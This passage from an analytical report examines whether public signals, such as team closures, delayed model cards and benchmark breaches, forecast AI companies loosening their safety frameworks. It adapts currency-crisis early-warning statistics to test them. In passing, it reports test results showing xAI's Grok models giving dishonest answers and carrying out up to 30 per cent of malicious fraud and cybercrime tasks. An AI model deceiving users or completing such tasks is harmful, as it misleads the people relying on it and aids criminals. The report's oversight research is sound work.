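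Testing the models themselves is much faster. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that repeatedly tests what models refuse to write about, using a dataset of more than 400 social issues. The researchers applied it to GPT-4.1, GPT-5, OpenAI's moderation tool, and DeepSeek in English and Chinese. They report that it can detect changes in company policy, including unannounced ones.

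AI Watchman covers content rules rather than the severe risks in safety frameworks. A similar system could send models the same set of dangerous requests every week and record how often they complied. Outsiders could run it without the company's cooperation and without waiting for a report. But refusals might change because of a new model, a new filter or a mistake in training, even if the company hadn't decided to relax a rule.

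xAI's own test results show how easily such measurements can mislead. Between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, its dishonesty rate fell from 49 to 27 per cent. Over the same period, the share of malicious tasks that its models carried out on AgentHarm, a test that includes fraud and cybercrime, rose from 14 to 30 per cent. (These figures use the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering.) Someone looking back from the June 2026 framework could call the second result an early warning, but with so many tests in each report, at least one will usually have got worse before any revision.

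### Which signals come early enough

| Signal | Public from | What happened to the rules | Interval | Was it about the same rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team | November 2023 | Meta agrees to write a framework | 6 months | No |
| OpenAI dissolves its Superalignment team | May 2024 | Version 2 mostly loosens the framework | 11 months | No |
| Google delays a model card | March 2025 | Version 3.0 mostly loosens the framework | 6 months | No |
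| OpenAI shortens testing | April 2025 | Version 2 mostly loosens the framework | 4 days | Partly, because outside testing became more discretionary |
| xAI releases Grok 4 without a report | July 2025 | The August framework mostly loosens earlier commitments | 5 weeks | Unclear |
| xAI exceeds its MASK limit | August 2025 | xAI removes the limit | 10 months | Yes |
| OpenAI disputes a safeguard rule | February 2026 | No new version by late November | More than 9 months so far | Not yet known |
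| Google disputes the need for new evaluations | February 2026 | Version 3.1 mostly strengthens the framework | 2 months | Unclear |

The MASK breach is the most useful of these signals because it was early and public, and it involved the rule that later changed. Departures and team closures can come just as early, and the press usually reports them within days, but they don't show which commitment is at risk. Outsiders can also see immediately when a report is late, though the cause may be trivial.

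Companies may cut testing short or start lobbying well before a rule changes. In the examples here, outsiders learned of the shortened testing just before the rule changed and of the lobbying months after it happened, so both signs are more useful to employees, testers and officials than to the public. Annual scores come even later and mostly describe the previous year's conduct.

The easiest check is to compare each new model report with the numerical limits in the company's framework. This would have caught xAI's breach on the day the company published the figure. However, the check only works while the framework contains numerical limits, and xAI's has had none for MASK since June 2026.

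## How well do these signals predict later weakening?

xAI exceeded its dishonesty limit ten months before it removed the limit, but one correct warning doesn't show how often such warnings are right. Nobody appears to have published that figure for any signal from an AI company, whether in its language or its conduct. Companies have also revised their frameworks too few times to settle the question, and with so few cases a worthless signal can easily look useful.

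Barkett and colleagues leave the closest existing proposal to future work. Their test for telling learning from normalization checks whether revisions follow safety information or competitive events. They would apply it to model cards as well as frameworks, and would add public testimony from former OpenAI staff, including Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, to the same timeline. Several of these accounts describe standards slipping as one release after another caused no visible harm.

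Neither project would show whether executives soften their language before their companies weaken safety commitments. Testing that would take a dated record of executives' remarks, which nobody has collected, and a list of weakenings, which Zhu's comparison of frameworks provides.

### Scoring a warning signal

Economists have worked on a similar problem for decades. In *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998) tried to give early warning of crises in which a country's currency falls sharply or its central bank uses up its reserves defending it. They tracked monthly figures such as exports and share prices, and when one passed a set threshold, they counted it as a signal that a crisis might follow within 24 months.

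Each month then belongs in one of four cells. Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, label the cells A to D, and the same grid works for safety commitments:

| | A weakening follows in time | No weakening follows in time |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A | B |
| No signal | C | D |

Four measures come from these cells:

precision = A / (A + B)

recall = A / (A + C)

false alarm rate = B / (B + D)

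noise-to-signal ratio = false alarm rate / recall

Precision is the share of signals that are followed by a weakening, and recall is the share of weakenings that are preceded by a signal. The false alarm rate is the share of periods without a later weakening in which the signal appeared. The noise-to-signal ratio is the false alarm rate divided by recall, so lower is better. At a ratio of 1, the signal is equally common whether or not a weakening follows, so it does not help predict one.

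The ratio also shows how much a signal should change a forecast:

odds of a weakening after a signal = usual odds of a weakening / noise-to-signal ratio

Berg and Pattillo examined 17 indicators, and the best was the real exchange rate's deviation from its trend, with a ratio of 0.25. A signal with that ratio multiplies the odds of the event by four. If the event happens in 10 per cent of periods, the odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, or 31 per cent, so most alarms are still false. If it happens in 75 per cent of periods, the odds rise from 3:1 to 12:1, or 92 per cent. The same signal is therefore about three times as precise in the second case.

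None of these measures accounts for lead time. A signal that appears the day before each weakening scores as well as one that appears six months before, so a researcher should report the typical lead time separately.

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, explains in *Evaluating EWIs* (2018) that a lower threshold for an early warning indicator (EWI) catches more events but also raises more false alarms. The right balance depends on who is using the warning. A regulator that can respond by sending the company a letter can tolerate many false alarms, but a hospital that would have to replace its AI supplier can't.

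### How well a forecast does without any signal

In nine of the twelve revisions that Zhu traced, most of the existing commitments that changed became looser. Someone who predicted before every revision that it would mostly weaken the framework would have been right 75 per cent of the time without reading a single interview. (By coincidence, 75 per cent is also the share of individual changed commitments that companies loosened.)

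A forecaster can give a probability instead of a yes or no, and the Brier score measures how good such forecasts are. For each revision, take the difference between the forecast and the result, with 1 for a weakening and 0 for anything else, and square it. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. A forecaster who said "75 per cent" every time would score:

[9 × (0.75 − 1)² + 3 × (0.75 − 0)²] / 12 = 0.1875

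Always forecasting 50 per cent would score 0.25, as would always forecasting 100 per cent. A signal is worth following only if it helps forecasters score below 0.1875.

The 75 per cent figure is uncertain. Even if the twelve revisions were independent, its 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 47 to 91 per cent. The figure may also change over time. Zhu found that companies loosened 78 per cent of the commitments they changed in revisions issued before California's SB 53 took effect, and 72 per cent in those issued afterwards, but there are too few revisions to attribute the difference to the law.

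### An invented signal that looks useful

Suppose a researcher checks whether executives complained about the cost of safety testing in the six months before each of 12 framework revisions. She finds complaints before six of the nine revisions that mostly weakened a framework, and before one of the other three.

| | Mostly weakened | Did not mostly weaken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 6 | 1 | 7 |
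| No complaint | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 9 | 3 | 12 |

Six of the seven revisions that followed a complaint mostly weakened the framework, so her precision is 86 per cent. Among revisions with no complaint before them, 60 per cent did. Her recall is 67 per cent, because complaints came before six of the nine weakenings. Complaints also came before a third of the other revisions, which gives a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.5.

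To see how much luck could explain, imagine that complaints have nothing to do with revisions and scatter the seven complaints at random over the twelve revisions. There are 792 ways to do this, and in 288 of them at least six complaints land on weakenings. A worthless signal would therefore look this good 36 per cent of the time. (This is Fisher's exact test, and 0.36 is its one-sided p-value.)

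With only twelve revisions, a very strong signal could still get below the usual 5 per cent cutoff. It would have to appear before at least seven of the nine weakenings without a false alarm, or before all nine with only one false alarm. A moderately good signal needs more data. If the complaints kept the same success rates, the researcher would need about 48 revisions, four times as many, to get below the cutoff (p = 0.046).

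The same problem appears in the Brier score. If the researcher forecasts an 86 per cent chance of weakening after a complaint and 60 per cent otherwise, her score improves from 0.1875 to 0.171, but only because she took those percentages from the revisions she was forecasting. If she forecasts each revision using only the other eleven, she scores 0.253 with the complaints and 0.223 with just the overall rate of weakening. The complaints make her forecasts worse, and she would do slightly better by forecasting 50 per cent every time, which scores 0.25.

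### Predicting the direction of a revision and predicting its date

The invented signal concerns what happens when a company revises its framework. Customers and regulators also want to know when the revision will happen, which is much harder to predict.

OpenAI issued one new version of its framework in the 35 months to late November 2026. A forecaster who predicted a weakening in one of those months, chosen at random, would have had about a 3 per cent chance of being right. If the complaints are as good at picking out months as they were at picking out weakenings, with the same noise-to-signal ratio of 0.5, they double the odds from 1:34 to 2:34. That gives a precision of about 6 per cent for timing, compared with 86 per cent for direction.

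A longer window makes timing easier to predict but the prediction less useful. Kaminsky and colleagues allowed 24 months for a crisis to arrive. Most active developers will probably revise their frameworks within two years, so almost any signal would come before a revision.

Some signals may help predict either when a company will change its framework or in which direction, but not both. When a company is about to finish a much more capable model, it has a reason to revise its framework soon, but it could tighten the rules or loosen them. A complaint about a particular rule is better evidence of direction, but the company may take years to act on it.

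### How the currency warnings did on new crises

The currency work is useful here mainly because other economists tested it on crises its designers had not seen. Berg and Pattillo asked how much warning the method would have given of the 1997 Asian financial crisis. They defined a crisis as a rise of more than three standard deviations above average in a combined measure of falling exchange rates and reserves.

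They set the thresholds using data only up to April 1995, because in April 1997 nobody could have known whether a signal from the previous two years would turn out to be right. They then combined the indicators into one estimated probability of a crisis, giving more weight to those with lower noise-to-signal ratios, and compared it with what happened next. A crisis followed within 24 months of 122 of the 460 monthly observations, or 27 per cent.

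| | Alarm when the estimated risk is above 50% | Alarm when it is above 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Number of alarms | 6 | 83 |
| Precision | 83% | 37% |
| Recall | 4% | 25% |
| Noise-to-signal ratio | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Frequency of a crisis without an alarm | 26% | 24% |
| Months called correctly | 74% | 69% |

With the higher cutoff, five of the six alarms were right and the noise-to-signal ratio looks very good, but the system missed 96 per cent of the months before a crisis. A low ratio can just mean that a signal rarely appears, so anyone who reports the ratio should also report recall.

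With the lower cutoff, a crisis followed 37 per cent of alarms and 24 per cent of months without an alarm. Berg and Pattillo found this better than guessing (p = 0.014). Their test probably overstates the certainty, because neighbouring months in one country often precede the same crisis. The share of months called correctly is also misleading, because always predicting "no crisis" would have been right in 73 per cent of months while missing every crisis.

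The method did poorly on some of the countries that mattered most. Throughout 1996, it put the risk below 17 per cent for Thailand and Indonesia, which both had crises in 1997. It put the risk above 30 per cent for Brazil and the Philippines, which did not have a crisis by this definition.

Other studies had similarly mixed results. Edison's *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* extended the method and found that it predicted some of the 1997 and 1998 crises fairly well but had several weaknesses. Bespalova's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly…signals of currency crises* chose indicators using data from 1975 to 1995 and tested them on data from 1996 to 2002. Only four worked in both periods.

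These economists had monthly statistics from many countries and dozens of past crises, while anyone studying AI companies has twelve coded revisions and no record of remarks. If signals from AI companies predict as well as the currency indicators did, they would justify looking more closely at a company, but not assuming that it was about to drop a rule.

### Why a signal can look better than it is

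Most of the dated cases from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were found by starting with a known change and looking back for something that came before it. Another currency model shows that a good fit to past events can go with poor predictions of later ones. Sachs, Tornell and Velasco built it to explain why some countries suffered more than others after Mexico's crisis of December 1994, and it accounted for 69 per cent of the variation among 20 countries. When Berg and Pattillo used the same approach to rank countries for 1997, even the best version explained only 5 per cent of the variation in the actual rankings.

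Tornell later published a revised model that did much better for 1997. Berg and Pattillo point out that the changes were apparently small and that he made them after the crisis. A researcher who already knows which promises Anthropic dropped has the same freedom to choose which remarks count as signals and how far back to look.

Searching through many phrases can also produce false signals. Wilfley and colleagues sorted OpenAI's vocabulary into 75 concepts for a different purpose. Suppose a researcher tested whether each concept became rarer before a safety commitment weakened. If no concept had predictive value and each had a 5 per cent chance of passing, about four would pass by luck (75 × 0.05 = 3.75). If the concepts were also independent, the chance of at least one passing would be 98 per cent. The researcher could then write a plausible explanation for any that passed.

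Indicators that experts favour can also fail this way. Kaminsky and colleagues listed output and share prices among the five indicators with the best record. On Berg and Pattillo's somewhat different set of countries and years, industrial production had a noise-to-signal ratio of 1.14 and share prices 1.59, both worse than the ratio of 1 expected from random signals.

Adjusting a threshold until it fits past events is another kind of search. *Signaling Crises* reports that this makes a warning system look better on old data but perform worse on new data. It recommends instead deciding in advance how much a missed crisis matters compared with a false alarm, and building that judgement into the model.

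The twelve revisions also provide fewer than twelve independent results, because they come from only seven companies and four are xAI's. If one company's chief executive complains about safety rules every month, the complaints will precede every revision that company makes. If most of those revisions weaken the framework, one person's habit will look like several successful predictions. Researchers can check for this by repeating the analysis with each company left out in turn. They can also shuffle signals between whole companies, instead of between individual revisions, when estimating what chance alone could produce.

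Executives' remarks and revisions to safety policies may have a common cause. After a competitor releases a powerful model, an executive might complain that week about the cost of testing, and the company might loosen its rules three months later. The remark would still help predict the change, but so would the competitor's release, which is public. A legal deadline could likewise prompt both the remark and the revision. To show that remarks improve predictions, a researcher has to compare forecasts that use them with forecasts based only on the dates of model releases and new laws.

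Finally, a signal can stop working once people know about it. Berg and Pattillo raise this possibility for currency crises, because governments and lenders might act on a warning and prevent the crisis. Similarly, employees at an AI company might read about executives' complaints about a safety rule, object, and persuade the company to keep it. The researcher would then record a false alarm, even though the warning had helped prevent a weakening. A company that knew researchers were counting these complaints could also tell its executives to stop making them, and could then weaken the rule without warning.

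### Evidence from company filings and climate targets

Research on other companies gives some reason to think that changes in wording can come before bad news. "Lazy Prices", by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, compared US companies' quarterly and annual reports with their earlier ones. An investor who bought shares in companies that had barely changed their wording and bet against those that had changed it a lot would have earned up to 1.88 percentage points a month more than standard models of share returns predict. Changes in the annual reports also predicted lower profits and even bankruptcies. Share prices did not react when the reports came out, which suggests that investors had missed the changes.

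The method transfers well to AI companies because it compares each company with its own past and doesn't require anyone to judge whether the tone is firm or soft. However, an effect of that size is less useful here. An investor can profit from a signal that is only slightly better than chance by investing across hundreds of companies, but someone watching five AI developers needs the signal to be right about each one. The study also predicted profits and share prices, not broken or weakened promises. Annual reports are legal filings, so they are more like safety frameworks than podcast interviews.

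Corporate climate targets are a closer match for AI companies' safety promises. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu followed 1,041 companies whose targets for reducing emissions ended in 2020. Of these, 88 companies, or about 8 per cent, missed their targets. Another 320, or 31 per cent, stopped mentioning the target in their disclosures. The researchers found no significant change in share prices or environmental ratings in response to the missed targets, although companies' ratings had improved when they announced the targets.

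The study measured what became of the promises and how people responded, so it provides a base rate rather than a warning signal. It does bear on whether companies are likely to soften their language before they break a promise. A company has a reason to prepare the public only if it expects the public to notice. If most promises can lapse without anyone objecting, executives may say nothing beforehand. AI developers' best-known promises get far more attention than an ordinary emissions target, so any early softening is more likely to concern a promise to pause than an obscure rule about test frequency.

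### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would start with a short list of signals, published before anyone collects the data. The list might include an executive criticising a particular rule, a company removing a safety page, and a model report showing a result outside the company's own limit. Each signal needs a written definition that two people would apply in the same way.

For signals measured by degree, such as the share of firm verbs on a company's safety pages, the currency work offers a good way to set the threshold. Kaminsky and colleagues compared each country with its own history. For example, a country might trigger a signal when its domestic credit growth was in the highest fifth of its recorded values. Similarly, a company's language could count as soft in any month when it fell in the softest tenth of that company's own record, so that the threshold would account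 for how bluntly or cautiously the company usually writes.

The researchers would fill in one row per company per month, including months when nothing happened. Twelve companies over five years would give 720 rows, but the precision of the results would depend mostly on the number of revisions, which might be only a few dozen.

One group of coders should record the signals, and a separate group who haven't seen them should code the frameworks, recording strengthened commitments as carefully as weakened ones. If executives complain about a rule as often before their company tightens it as before the company weakens it, complaints predict that the rule will change but not in which direction.

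The coders should also match each signal to the type of rule it concerns. Zhu sorts commitments into nine categories, including outside involvement, disclosure, security, and what the company must do after a bad test result. A complaint about outside testers should count as a correct prediction only if the company then loosens a rule about outside involvement. This standard is hard to meet because only 20 of the 479 material changes in the twelve revisions concern outside involvement, compared with 86 for governance.

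Even a successful prediction would cover only the text of a company's framework. To predict whether the company follows it, researchers would need to score breaches separately, and they could do so only for rules where outsiders can check compliance.

The researchers should forecast timing and direction separately. On 1 March, for instance, they might publish a 20 per cent chance that a company will issue a new version by the end of August, and an 80 per cent chance that any new version will mostly loosen existing commitments. If a mostly looser version appears in June, the timing forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64 and the direction forecast gets 0.04, where lower is better. One poor score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, so the forecasts should be judged only by their average score over many cases.

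The researchers should score three sets of forecasts on the same revisions. The first would use only the base rate, the second would add the calendar of model releases and legal deadlines, and the third would also add the language signals. The language signals add predictive value only if the third set scores better than the second. With a 12-month window, nobody can call a remark from November 2026 a false alarm before November 2027.

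OpenAI's promised rewrite would be a good first case because forecasters can still record their predictions before the new text appears. Collecting 48 revisions would take much longer. Zhu found 19 pairs of consecutive versions in almost three years, and at that rate 48 new ones would take about seven years. Ten of the 19 date from the first seven months of 2026. At that pace, collecting 48 would take just under three years, but four of those ten were minor edits by Anthropic.
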